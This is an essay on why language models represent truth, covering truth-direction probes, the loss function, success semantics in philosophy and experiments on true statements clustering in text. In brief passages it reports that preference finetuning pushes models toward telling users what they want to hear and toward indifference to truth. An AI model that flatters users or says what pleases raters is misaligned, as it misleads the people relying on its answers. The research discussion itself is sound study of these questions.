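# Why language models come to track truth: usefulness for prediction, rewards for truthfulness, or social acceptability in the training data

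## The two explanations and what each one predicts

A large language model gets its abilities by predicting the next word across a very large body of writing in which nobody has marked any sentence as true or false. Yet researchers can often tell whether a simple statement is true from the numbers a model computes while processing it. There are two popular explanations. One is that the model learns to track truth because doing so helps it predict what comes next or earn good ratings in later training. The other is that it learns to track something that usually accompanies truth in writing, above all what is socially acceptable to say, and appears to track truth only because the two rarely occur separately.

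They do come apart sometimes. Consider three statements:

- Vaccination eradicated smallpox. (True, and welcome nearly everywhere.)
- People use only ten percent of their brains. (False, and widely believed.)
- Most people who lose weight by dieting regain much of it within a few years. (True, and unwelcome in, say, a forum for dieters.)

If a model's internal "true" signal is high for "Paris is in France" and low for "Paris is in Japan", we can test what the signal follows by running these three statements through the model. The signal should be high for the smallpox statement on either explanation, so that result doesn't distinguish them. For the brain statement, the signal should be low if it follows truth and high if it follows common belief. For the diet statement, it should be high if it follows truth and low if it follows acceptability among dieters. Statements like the last two, where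 truth differs from something it usually coincides with, are called divergent statements, and most of the argument depends on them.

### Training a model and reading its activations

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives the opening of a passage and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the opening "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. Training then adjusts the model's parameters slightly, so that the token that really came next would get a higher probability another time. The number that training reduces is the loss. In pretraining it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model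 gave to each actual next token:

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, the loss on the token "Louisiana" is 0.11 if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the model gives it 0.1. The formula doesn't take into account whether a passage is true, so if a passage places New Orleans in Texas, a model gets a lower loss on that token by giving "Texas" a higher probability.

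Developers usually follow this with preference finetuning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and further training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. Often a second model, trained to predict people's ratings, rates the answers instead. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that such methods make models better at "telling users what they want to hear", which may or may not be true.

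A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which each layer of the model then rewrites. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) examines a version of Meta's LLaMA with 60 layers. Layers pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so researchers look at the activations at the end of a statement, the only ones that can reflect the whole statement.

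A probe is a small separate classifier that receives an activation, without the words that produced it, and classifies it as true or false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a simple method that subtracts the average activation of many false statements, μ⁻, from the average activation of many true statements, μ⁺, to get θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. For a new activation x, the probe computes p(x) = σ(θ · x), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The line along θ is called a truth direction because true and false statements separate along it in the space of activations.

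This works well on simple factual sentences. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, the probes classified more than 95% of those statements correctly, though the two topics have almost nothing in common. Probes do worse on harder material. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, probed three small models on the models' own free-form answers to trivia questions. Their best-designed probes scored between 0.57 and 0.76 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe's accuracy can fall to chance on statements that require counting over a list of more than two items.

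### Which pressure, and which property

The common question of whether models track truth "because it is useful" or "because it is socially acceptable" combines two separate questions. The first is which training pressure produced the state, prediction or finetuning. The second is whether the state now follows truth or a correlate of truth (a property that usually goes with truth in text but can differ from it). Any answer to one is compatible with any answer to the other.

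| | The state follows truth | The state follows a correlate |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction produced it** | Knowing what is true lowers the loss on later text | Knowing what people accept, believe or repeat lowers the loss on later text |
| **Finetuning produced it** | Raters or automatic checkers reward correct answers | Raters reward answers that please them or sound right |

The usual wording makes it easy to miss the top right cell, where a state is useful for prediction and tracks social acceptability. Suppose that 80% of the passages that state what percentage of their brains people use say "ten", and the rest give some other figure. If the model gives "ten" a probability of p, its expected loss on that token is −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p), counting all the other figures together. The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when p is 0.8. A model that gave "ten" a probability of only 0.1 because the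 claim is false would have a loss of 1.86. Pretraining therefore rewards knowledge of what people say about brains, including myths, so a state that tracks social acceptability could be useful in the same sense as one that tracks truth.

A model could predict the myth well without having a high "true" signal for it. It could represent the claim as false, also represent that people like to repeat it, and use both when it predicts. There is some evidence that outputs and internal signals can differ in this way. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) finetuned Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures, and the model answered questions about its identity in character 98% of the time. But on a probe scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, the finetuning raised the scores of false statements the figure would have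 believed by only 0.05. What a model writes is therefore weak evidence about whether it internally represents a claim as true.

Actual studies can be hard to place in the table. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show that prediction alone can produce a truth direction in a small artificial model, which puts their result in the top row. But in their artificial data the "true" answer for a subject is by definition the one that appears frequently, so the result fits both columns equally well. For the bottom right cell, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that finetuning on human preferences shifts models' outputs towards indifference to truth. This is evidence that the pressure exists, but it does not show whether any internal state comes to follow approval as a result.

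### A probe that has learned only its labels

Both questions assume that the model has some state of its own for the probe to find, which may not be true. An experimenter builds a probe by labelling a set of statements true or false and fitting a classifier to reproduce the labels from the model's activations. In a space of d dimensions, a flat boundary can split almost any set of d + 1 points into two groups in every possible way. Activations in Gemma-2-2b, one of the small models that Bhandari and colleagues probed, have 2,304 dimensions, so a probe could match the labels of 2,305 statements perfectly even if those labels were random.

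Researchers guard against this by testing the probe on statements it has not seen. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct check in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and fitted four kinds of probe to statements about animals. On unseen statements, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on the same measure as before. With the real weights, all four scored 1.0. So, at least on that dataset, the separation came from pretraining and not from the probes themselves.

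A weaker worry remains, which is that a probe may track something other than truth. A pretrained model's activations carry information about many things, and a probe will use whatever mixture best reproduces the labels. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probe learns to predict the label, which matches the truth only if the experimenter got every label right. One of the standard datasets includes the sentence that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but scientifically doubtful. The same ambiguity can arise even when every label is correct. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) concerns probes fitted only on contexts where a model complies with its instructions. Fitting on those contexts alone cannot separate truth from the prescribed answer, even when the truth is still recoverable from the activations.

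### Four companions of truth

People often use "social acceptability" loosely to mean everything that goes along with truth in text. The term covers at least four properties, which don't always occur together or with truth.

A statement is *acceptable to assert* if the community that wrote or rated the text would approve of saying it. It is *commonly believed* if most people in that community think it is true, whether or not they would say so. For example, guests may praise a dinner that none of them enjoyed, and everyone in an office may share an opinion of their manager that nobody voices. Unlike truth, acceptability also depends on the community. The diet statement is unwelcome in the dieters' forum but ordinary in a medical journal.

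*Endorsement by experts* can differ from what most people believe. Astronomers accept that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, but most people would guess that this is false. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the claim as a test item for that reason. Experts can also be wrong. Sturgeon and colleagues include the claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, which a physicist of Darwin's day would have endorsed.

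*Frequency in text* doesn't depend on anyone's attitude. "The moon is made of cheese" is a common string of words that nobody believes. Of the properties that tend to accompany truth, researchers have found this one the easiest to separate from it, because adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth but can leave the most likely next word unchanged. When a sentence begins by saying that Paris is not in some country, LLaMA-2-70B still ranks "France" above every other country as the next word, which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability the model gave it. It was 0.85 for statements about where cities are and −0.63 for their negations. For statements about Spanish translations it was 0.95, and for their negations −0.89. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where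 truth and probability were negatively correlated, so the truth direction is not simply a measure of how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark state that they did not try to separate truth from being uncontroversial, widely believed, or believed by educated people.

A test that separates truth from one property that usually accompanies it may not isolate the others. The brain statement is both commonly believed and acceptable to say, so a high signal on it would be evidence against the state following truth, but wouldn't show whether it follows common belief or acceptability. The diet statement helps distinguish these because many people believe it, but it is unwelcome on the forum.

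### Observations that could tell the cases apart

Behaviour on divergent statements is evidence about which column of the two-by-two table applies. The test is fair only if the model has the relevant knowledge, because a model that has learned nothing about Mercury's rotation will get Mercury wrong whatever its internal state tracks. The result may also depend on when in training the model is tested. Wen and colleagues gave saved versions of OLMo3, an open model, a set of obviously true and obviously false examples and then asked about surprising truths and common misconceptions. As pretraining went on, the model's answers alternated between following what is true and following what sounds true, while its scores on ordinary tasks stayed stable. The study measured answers, not internal states, but it is a reason for some caution about a probe result from a single saved version.

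The stage of training at which the state appears is evidence about whether prediction or rewards for truthfulness produced it. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on Llama-3.1-8B before finetuning and applied them to the same model afterwards. Their accuracy stayed within four percentage points of that of probes fitted on the finetuned model itself. The direction for refusing harmful requests, by contrast, changed a great deal. So prediction probably produced the truth direction that these probes find, although finetuning might still change what an existing state tracks. The study used only simple, unambiguous statements, and its results don't show whether the state tracks truth or social acceptability.

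The remaining observation comes from removing the state. The experimenter replaces each activation x with x − (θ̂ · x)θ̂, where θ̂ is the truth direction scaled to length one. This deletes the component along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model was using the state, something should get worse. The model might predict ordinary text less well, give fewer correct answers, or only give answers that raters like less, and which of these happens helps distinguish the explanations. The table gives the pure cases, but a real model could mix them.

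| Case | Signal on divergent statements | When the state appears | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, truth | Low for the brain myth, high for the diet fact | During pretraining | Loss rises where later text depends on what is true |
| Prediction, correlate | Follows the correlate: if acceptability, high for the myth and low for the diet fact | During pretraining | Loss rises where later text depends on the correlate; knowledge of divergent facts survives |
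| Finetuning, truth | Low for the myth, high for the diet fact | During finetuning; weak or absent before | Answers become less correct; loss on ordinary text barely moves |
| Finetuning, correlate | Follows what raters approve of | During finetuning; weak or absent before | Answers please raters less and may become no less correct |
| Labels only | Erratic, and different for probes with different training statements | No particular stage | No more than removing a random direction |

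## The argument that tracking truth helps a system succeed

The loss formula does not refer to truth, so the claim that knowing what is true lowers the loss needs an argument. Some critics of language models argue that because training rewards only the prediction of words, nothing inside a model can be sensitive to whether those words are true. The best-known reply is that true beliefs help with many goals other than truth, and that predicting words may be one of them. Philosophers have debated the general form of this reply for about a century, mostly with animals and people in mind, and have found many cases in which it fails.

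### The sceptical argument

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that a language model can't get meaning from its training data. A language pairs forms, such as strings of letters, with meanings, and the data contain only the forms. Human writers also intend to communicate something and have some idea of what their readers already know, which a model can't get from text either. They conclude that it can only stitch forms together using "probabilistic information about how they combine". They call such a system a stochastic parrot, "stochastic" meaning that chance affects its output.

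Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, applies the argument to truth with three prompts. A model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". The first answer is true of the real world, the second is hardly a claim at all, and the third is true only in Tolkien's novels. Each time, the model supplies words that are likely to come next in human writing. Shanahan concludes that the model's internal mechanisms, "whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of what it predicts. A model may store knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but it cannot check a sentence against the world.

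*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) restates the inference that, because training consists of token prediction from start to finish, any beliefs a model has must be about "the statistical correlations between tokens" in its data.

Shanahan has since qualified his position. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejects the view that a model is "just" a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. He says his concern is when the word "belief" is appropriate. He thinks the word originally belongs to situations like one where someone walks over to a pot, sees whether it is full of water and acts accordingly. A bare model can't do that. A system that takes in images, retrieves web pages or controls a robot comes closer, and Shanahan thinks we need less caution about the word as developers add such abilities. But whatever we decide about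 the word, we can investigate whether a mechanism inside a model responds to truth, because that is a question about causes.

### Prediction as the goal and truth as the means

Levinstein and Herrmann accept the sceptics' premise that training rewards only the prediction of tokens, but they deny that this settles how the model arrives at its probabilities. Being able to tell truth from falsehood might be very useful for predicting the next token. If it is, training could produce that ability because it lowers the loss.

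Their example is an investor who cares only about her returns. It would be a mistake to infer that she has no beliefs about companies because she is "merely" maximising profit, since she needs those beliefs to decide what to buy. Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, makes the point precisely. An agent chooses the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) · U(a, s)

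Here s ranges over the possible states of the world, P(s) is how probable the agent thinks each state is, and U(a, s) is how much the agent values the result of doing a in that state. Everything the investor cares about is in U, but she can't choose well without P. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) object to the sceptical inference for a similar reason. They argue that engineers' use of next-token prediction to train models does not show that the models are only next-token predictors.

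This defeats the claim that a model *cannot* be sensitive to truth, but it doesn't establish that any model is. Levinstein and Herrmann call that question largely empirical. A sceptic could also accept that a model keeps track of something in order to predict, but deny that it is the kind of state that can be true or false, and they leave this objection unanswered. To make progress on it, they propose identifying a model's latent variables, the unobserved quantities it uses to make predictions, and asking whether these amount to a model of the world. When we predict coin tosses, for example, the coin's bias is a latent variable, because we never see it but use it to predict the tosses.

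### What makes a belief succeed

The idea that success and truth are connected goes back at least to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. In a 1927 passage quoted in *Success semantics* (Nanay, 2012), Ramsey described a chicken whose behaviour towards some caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous. He suggested that we might call this behaviour a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous, which is true if they are. In 1990, J. T. Whyte extended this idea to all beliefs. On his account, known as success semantics, a belief is true under whatever condition guarantees that acting on it will satisfy the believer's desires.

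The theory has well-known problems. Suppose I want cookies and believe they are in the kitchen cupboard. Whether my trip succeeds also depends on my other beliefs, such as where the kitchen is. Defenders answer that each belief contributes to many actions, so we can work out its content by comparing them, much as we solve simultaneous equations. But the cupboard may be locked, and then I fail even though all my beliefs are true. Whyte replied that I also act on a belief that nothing is in the way. Nanay argues that this doesn't help. If the extra belief is only what I need to be motivated, its truth doesn't guarantee success, but if we define it as whatever guarantees success, the theory becomes empty. Nanay would keep the theory only for simple states that directly guide movement. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that revised versions like this one also have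 unsolved problems.

Partial beliefs are another difficulty, which matters here because language models work with probabilities. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* gives the example of Ida, who thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true. She would accept a free bet that pays $500 if the claim is false. Her action succeeds exactly when the claim she half believes is false.

Taken literally, success semantics supports the sceptics more than it supports Levinstein and Herrmann. In the brain example, a prediction of "ten" succeeds if the writer wrote "ten", whatever is true of brains. Comparing many predictions only slightly narrows down what a state represents. A state that represents New Orleans as being in Louisiana would help with predictions about the city's governor, its time zone and its courts. These predictions could all succeed because New Orleans is in Louisiana, or because writers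 agree that it is. Ramsey did not mean the account to cover beliefs that people express in words.

Willard Van Orman Quine, David Papineau and Ruth Millikan also connected truth with success, using natural selection to explain why beliefs tend to be true, whatever gives those beliefs their content. Quine remarked that creatures who are always wrong in their inductions (inferences from past cases to new ones) have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die" before they reproduce. Training resembles selection in one respect, because it changes a model's parameters in ways that lower the loss. Accurate internal states might therefore help a model predict, much as accurate beliefs may help animals survive.

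### When a false alarm is cheap

Stephen Stich objected that natural selection favours reproduction, and that false beliefs can serve reproduction better than true ones. *The selective advantage of representing correctly* (Nanay 2023) illustrates the objection with two mice. The jumpy mouse has a cat detector that goes off whenever anything approaches, including the shadow of a plane. The calm mouse's detector goes off only when the mouse smells a cat and sees whiskers. The calm mouse is right far more often, but it fails to detect a cat without whiskers, and that mistake can kill it.

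A made-up example shows how much accuracy a mouse can lose and still do better than a more accurate one. Suppose a group of jumpy mice and a group of calm mice each hear 1,000 noises, 20 of which are made by cats. Running away uses 1 unit of energy and always works. The jumpy mice run from every noise, while the calm mice run from 16 of the 20 cats and from 10 harmless noises.

| | Jumpy mice | Calm mice |
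|---|---|---|
| Noises judged correctly | 2% | 98.6% |
| Chance of a cat, given an alarm | 2% | 62% |
| Chance of an alarm, given a cat | 100% | 80% |
| Total cost if a missed cat costs 500 | 1,000 | 2,026 |
| Total cost if a missed cat costs 100 | 1,000 | 426 |

The jumpy mice do better whenever the harm from a missed cat exceeds about 244 units, although they are wrong 98% of the time. The middle two rows show what Peter Godfrey-Smith calls Cartesian reliability, which is high when few of the beliefs a system forms are false, and Jamesian reliability, which is high when the system misses few truths. Improving one often makes the other worse, and the better balance depends on the environment. An animal should avoid missing food when food is scarce and nothing is poisonous, but it should avoid mistaking poison for food when food is plentiful and has poisonous lookalikes.

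I don't think these cases count as heavily against true belief as Stich supposed. A third mouse could correctly estimate the chance of a cat at 2% and run anyway. If running loses it 1 point and staying loses it 500 when there is a cat, running is better whenever the chance of a cat exceeds 0.2%. This mouse does exactly what the jumpy mouse does without believing anything false. An animal needs a false belief to act this cautiously only if it can't keep its estimate separate from the stakes. The jumpy mouse's belief may not even be false, since its neural state might mean "something is coming", which is always right, rather than "a cat is coming", which is usually wrong. Roche and Sober ask how to choose between these two kinds of hypothesis in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*. The same question arises for a truth direction that might track either truth or common belief.

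Pretraining also creates no pressure towards false alarms. As with the ten-percent myth, a model does best by matching the actual frequencies. Suppose a word follows in 2% of cases. If all other words are treated as one outcome, a model that gives the word a probability of 0.02 has an expected loss of 0.10, while a model that gives it 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.69.

In some environments, an agent does better still by forming no belief about a matter. Levinstein and Herrmann cite work by Godfrey-Smith, Elliott Sober, Christopher Stephens and Rory Smead on when an agent should learn from its surroundings and when it should do the same thing every time. Godfrey-Smith's chapter *The signal detection model* is about which of the imperfect cues available to an organism should guide its behaviour. Suppose food is on the left on 95% of days, and a scent points to the correct side 90% of the time.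 An animal that always goes left finds food on 95% of days, but one that follows the scent finds it on only 90%. Even when the scent points to the right, the food is on the left 68% of the time, so the animal should ignore the scent.

A system that had to predict the food's location and was scored by log loss would benefit from the scent, because the scent should change its probabilities even when it shouldn't change the animal's choice. Its average loss would fall from 0.20 to 0.12. So a language model can gain from weak evidence about what is true when an animal would gain nothing from it. The gain has to justify the capacity it uses, because a model has limited parameters and many other things to represent.

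Stich also made the much stronger claim that we might do better with beliefs that had, instead of truth, one of the many properties similar to it. Loewer (1993), in *The Value of Truth*, quotes Stich's conclusion that most people, on reflection, would see no value in having true beliefs, and calls it "astonishing". The conclusion is hard to accept about people, but it is much less strange about language models, because a correlate of truth may be more useful than truth for predicting what people write.

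### Beliefs that other people reward

A mouse with false beliefs about cats can get eaten. People, however, have many beliefs on which they never act, and the main consequence of these may be how others react. In *Socially adaptive belief*, Daniel Williams defends the hypothesis that human belief formation is sensitive to social rewards and punishments. On this account, people sometimes form a belief because they unconsciously expect others to approve of it, and others often reward unfounded beliefs and punish reasonable ones. People who form beliefs this way are sincere, unlike guests who praise a dinner they know was bad.

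Williams uses the hypothesis to explain rationalisation, positive illusions, and people's resistance to evidence against views that are part of their group's identity. McKay and Dennett, in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, also argue that positive illusions are adaptive in themselves. Dennett had earlier written that natural selection "guarantees" that most of an organism's beliefs will be true, and that exceptions are rare.

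A belief's exposure to this pressure depends on the stakes. Someone who has to cross a frozen lake will suffer badly for a false belief about the ice, whatever their friends think. The same person loses almost nothing by being wrong about whether the founder of their political movement was honest, and may lose their friends by being right. A person might have both kinds of belief about one subject. *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* describes the view that people store beliefs in separate fragments tied to particular contexts, and so can hold inconsistent beliefs at the same time.

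Williams's mechanism applies directly only to the people who wrote the training text, because nobody befriends or shuns a model during pretraining for what it believes. If groups reward certain beliefs, their members will write accordingly, and a model that represents what each group accepts will predict its members' writing better. Bender, Gebru and colleagues similarly argue that people in positions of privilege are overrepresented in web text and that models absorb their worldview. They also cite a finding that the training data for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, included 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites. The parallel with people is closer in preference finetuning, because raters' approval changes the model.

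### Truth through human practice

Another answer to the sceptics does not assume that truth requires a match between a model's states and the world. Inferentialism, a theory of meaning that the philosopher Robert Brandom developed, explains a sentence's meaning by its role in reasoning. Understanding "this wire is copper" means knowing what would justify saying it and what follows from it, for instance that the wire conducts electricity. The norms of a community of speakers determine which inferences are correct.

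Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply Brandom's theory to language models. They hold that truth in a model is relative to its training data, and they propose a consensus theory of truth for models based on interaction with people and methods such as preference finetuning. On this account, a model reaches truth only through human practice. They acknowledge that the theory does not fit easily with how models process language and that their claims need more empirical support.

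The account suits a system that learns from text, since text contains many inferences. It has more trouble with divergent statements. If truth for a model were simply what its raters agree on, then a panel of raters who all believed the ten-percent myth would make it true for the model, and following truth would be the same as following common belief. An inferentialist could reply that human practice includes checking and correcting claims, so a community can be wrong by its own standards. That seems right to me, but by those standards the myth is wrong because of what people find when they study brains, and a model that followed the practice properly would have to follow that evidence too. Shanahan (2022) is stricter than the inferentialists and holds that a bare model can't apply even agreement with other speakers as a standard.

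### What a text predictor succeeds at

The investor example assumes that the investor profits by being right about companies. But share prices also depend on what other investors think. If she plans to sell next week, she can make money on a share she knows is overpriced, as long as someone will pay more for it. She still needs accurate beliefs, but the most important ones are about other investors.

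A text predictor succeeds to the extent that it gives a high probability to what somebody wrote. The argument from success therefore supports expecting a model to be accurate about what people write. It supports expecting the model to track whether statements are true only where truth affects what people write.

Text often depends on the facts it describes. People write that Armstrong was first on the Moon because he was, and a correct calculation of 17 × 24 ends in 408 whoever does it. In Shanahan's Frodo example, the text depends on a novel rather than the real world. Text about the brain is somewhere in between. The facts have little effect on a careless advertisement and a large effect on a neurology textbook, so knowing them helps a model predict some passages but not others.

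Nanay's (2023) view of animals supports the same conclusion. He thinks selection does favour correct representations when they directly guide action. An animal that eats apples has to represent an apple's location, size and weight correctly to pick it up. A model's only action in pretraining is to assign probabilities to possible next tokens, so the closest equivalents to the apple's properties are facts about the passage, such as its language, its subject and its writer's opinions. Whether a statement in the passage is true matters less directly.

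The philosopher Richard Feldman raised another objection to evolutionary arguments for human rationality: even if a strategy would be advantageous, it doesn't follow that we use it. A model could likewise lower its loss by memorising individual facts, or by working out what the writer believes, without a general signal for truth. How much a general signal would help depends on how reliably true statements occur alongside other true statements. We therefore have most reason to expect one on subjects where the facts constrain what most people write and no simpler signal predicts the text equally well. The ten-percent myth and the unwelcome fact about dieting fit both conditions poorly.

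Levinstein and Herrmann suggest an experiment that varies the pressure on a model to track truth. Researchers would ask the model to think hard about a sentence before probing it on that sentence. If this made a representation of truth easier to find, that would be some evidence that the pressure matters. But the request might also make the model represent more clearly what a careful writer would accept, so the experiment would need statements that careful writers get wrong.

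## How true sentences keeping company can make truth worth representing

A general signal for truth helps a model predict text only if the truth of one statement carries information about the next, as it often seems to. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat, and a reference book that names one capital city correctly will probably name the next correctly too. Ravfogel and colleagues use the term "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" for the idea that true statements tend to appear together in ordinary text, as do false ones. If so, a model that detects a falsehood early in a passage can lower its loss by assigning more probability to false statements afterwards. The hypothesis is closely related to the idea that models infer what kind of writer produced a text, but it doesn't require true and false statements to differ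 in style or vocabulary.

### The loss that one bit can save

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether this pressure alone can produce a truth direction by inventing a language in which every text has four tokens: a subject x, an attribute y, a second subject x′ and a second attribute y′. An example would be "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Each subject has one correct attribute, g(x). For each text, the generator tosses a biased coin, T. With probability ρ, T is 1 and both attributes are correct. Otherwise T is 0, and the generator draws both attributes at random from a list of m attributes. A text therefore has one true half and one false half only when one of the random draws happens to be correct.

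Suppose a model has read x, y and x′ and now has to predict y′. If it has memorised g but ignores what the first half reveals about T, the best probabilities it can give are:

P(y′ = g(x′)) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/m

P(y′ = a) = (1 − ρ)/m, for each wrong attribute a

A model that uses T does better. On true texts it can give the correct attribute a probability of 1, for a loss of zero. On false texts all m attributes are equally likely, so its loss is log m, and its average loss is (1 − ρ) log m. Subtract this from the first model's average loss and let m grow large, and what remains is

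L(without T) − L(with T) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) = H₂(ρ)

H₂(ρ) is the binary entropy of ρ, which measures how uncertain we are about a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. It is in bits when the logarithms are base 2. The saving is largest at ρ = 0.5, at 1 bit for each second attribute (0.69 in natural logarithms). At ρ = 0.99, the value in most of the experiments, it is only about 0.08 bits.

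Most of that 0.08 comes from the rare false texts. With 512 attributes, a model that ignores T spreads 1% of its probability over the whole list, so its loss on a random second attribute is 15.6 bits. A model that uses T has a loss of 9 bits, which is 6.6 bits lower on one text in a hundred. T is easy to infer because a random draw from 512 attributes will hardly ever produce the correct one for x.

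### Comparing the attribute in the text with the stored one

The smallest model in the study has a single layer of attention, the step in which a language model collects information from earlier tokens. The layer applies one learned matrix, W, to the vector of each token so far, averages the results, and adds the average to the current token's own vector. A normalisation step then divides the resulting vector by its length. Ravfogel and colleagues gave every token its own coordinates, which makes it possible to see what W has learned. One group of coordinates, written e below, marks tokens that the model has read. Another, written u, holds support for tokens that might come next.

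After training, W does roughly this to a subject x and an attribute y:

W·e(x) = −α₁·e(x) + β₁·u(g(x))

W·e(y) = α₂·e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂·u(y)

Here g⁻¹(y) is the subject that y belongs to, and the four coefficients are positive. So "France" adds support for "Paris" and subtracts the marker for "France", while "Paris" adds the marker for "France" and subtracts support for "Paris". These contributions cancel after "France Paris", but after "France Rome" four terms remain in the vector: minus France, plus Italy, plus Paris, and minus Rome. The squared length of the combined contribution is therefore smaller by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ for a true pair than for a false one.

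Normalisation turns this difference in length into a difference that a probe can detect. If all four coefficients are 1, the vector at the first attribute always contains two components of length 1, one for the token itself and one for its position in the text. For a true pair nothing else remains, so the squared length is 2. For a false pair there are also four leftover components of length ½, because attention has averaged over two tokens, so the squared length is 2 + 4 × ¼ = 3. After normalisation, the position component is 1/√2 = 0.71 for every true pair and 1/√3 = 0.58 for every false one. A probe can therefore classify every pair correctly by applying a threshold of 0.64 to this component. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation no linear probe could separate the pairs at this token.

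The same comparison changes the next prediction. After "France Paris Japan", the support for "Paris" cancels out, so "Tokyo" has a clear lead, and the shorter vector increases it. After "France Rome Japan", "Paris" keeps its support and ties with "Tokyo", so the model is less confident, as it should be when the second attribute is random.

The saved loss does not fully explain the truth direction, because in this simplified model the direction appears even when every training text is true. T is then always 1 and knowing it saves nothing, so the separation must be a by-product of learning to recall attributes. When the researchers made the model more realistic by also training the attention weights, the separation disappeared on purely true text, because attention moved to the current token and the first pair no longer affected the prediction. The separation came back if even one text in a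 thousand was false, so false texts do matter in this version.

### Memorisation first, separation later

With everything trainable, 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, training had two phases. The model memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches of 128 texts. It then gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1 even after a false first half, when the second attribute was random. The truth direction appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, after the model had seen about a million texts, only about 10,000 of them false. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident after false first halves.

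The order makes sense, because the model can't compare an attribute with the usual one until it has stored the usual one. The length of the delay depends on how many texts are false. When Ravfogel and colleagues raised ρ, the direction took longer to appear.

They repeated the experiment with English sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts such as where someone was born or which language they speak. They made false sentences by swapping in another attribute of the same kind, then joined sentences in pairs that were both true or both false. Small transformers with two, five or nine layers, trained from scratch on these pairs, also memorised first and separated true from false later. By the end of training, the separation in the final layer was nearly perfect.

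This setting is more natural, but it has two of the same limits as the artificial language. The researchers put the co-occurrence into the data themselves. They also trained each model on one kind of fact at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how a model could develop a single direction for unrelated kinds of fact, like the one Marks and Tegmark found for both number comparisons and Spanish translations.

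### False context in Llama 3

If ordinary pretraining text has the same structure, a model trained on it should rely less on its stored facts after false sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on sentences about which language a person speaks. The loss on the correct answer was 1.52 higher after two false sentences of the same kind than after two true ones. That is a 4.55-fold drop in probability, which would take an answer from 60% to 13%.

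They also added the truth direction, multiplied by three, to the model's activations at layer 11 as it read. This tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences.

The drop is what the hypothesis predicts, but it has a simpler possible explanation. After two false sentences about people's languages, the model may be following a local pattern in which people don't speak the language one would expect. Models can follow such patterns without any general signal for truth. Wen and colleagues gave OLMo3 models a few reviews with the positive and negative labels swapped, and at many points in training the larger models also swapped the label of a new review. A better test for Llama would put false sentences about something unrelated, such as chemistry, before the question about languages. If the probability of the correct answer still fell, a local pattern would be a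 much less likely cause.

### What the corpus figures count

Ravfogel and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that real text has this structure. They used *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that labels whether the events mentioned in documents happened. They kept the 71,274 events in its training portion with a "certain" label, of which 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, both events in a pair from the same document would be certain-false in 0.044% of cases. The actual figure was 0.090%, about twice as high, from which they conclude that false assertions cluster.

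I don't think the figures support that conclusion, because "certain-false" means that an event certainly did not happen according to the document, not that an assertion is false. In one example from the dataset, a driver braked but was "unable to stop in time". The event "stop" gets the certain-false label because the driver didn't stop, but the sentence reporting this may be true. Li and colleagues told annotators to use only the text, so annotators would label a battle certain-true if a document falsely said it took place.

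The documents are also a poor place to look for falsehoods. Ravfogel and colleagues call them news articles, but they are the introductory sections of English Wikipedia articles, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) collected for *MAVEN*. About a third are on military conflicts. The clusters are probably of failed attacks, cancelled concerts and the like. The labelling rules also add some clustering, because if an event did not happen, annotators had to give the same label to any event marked as its precondition, and the two will usually be in the same document.

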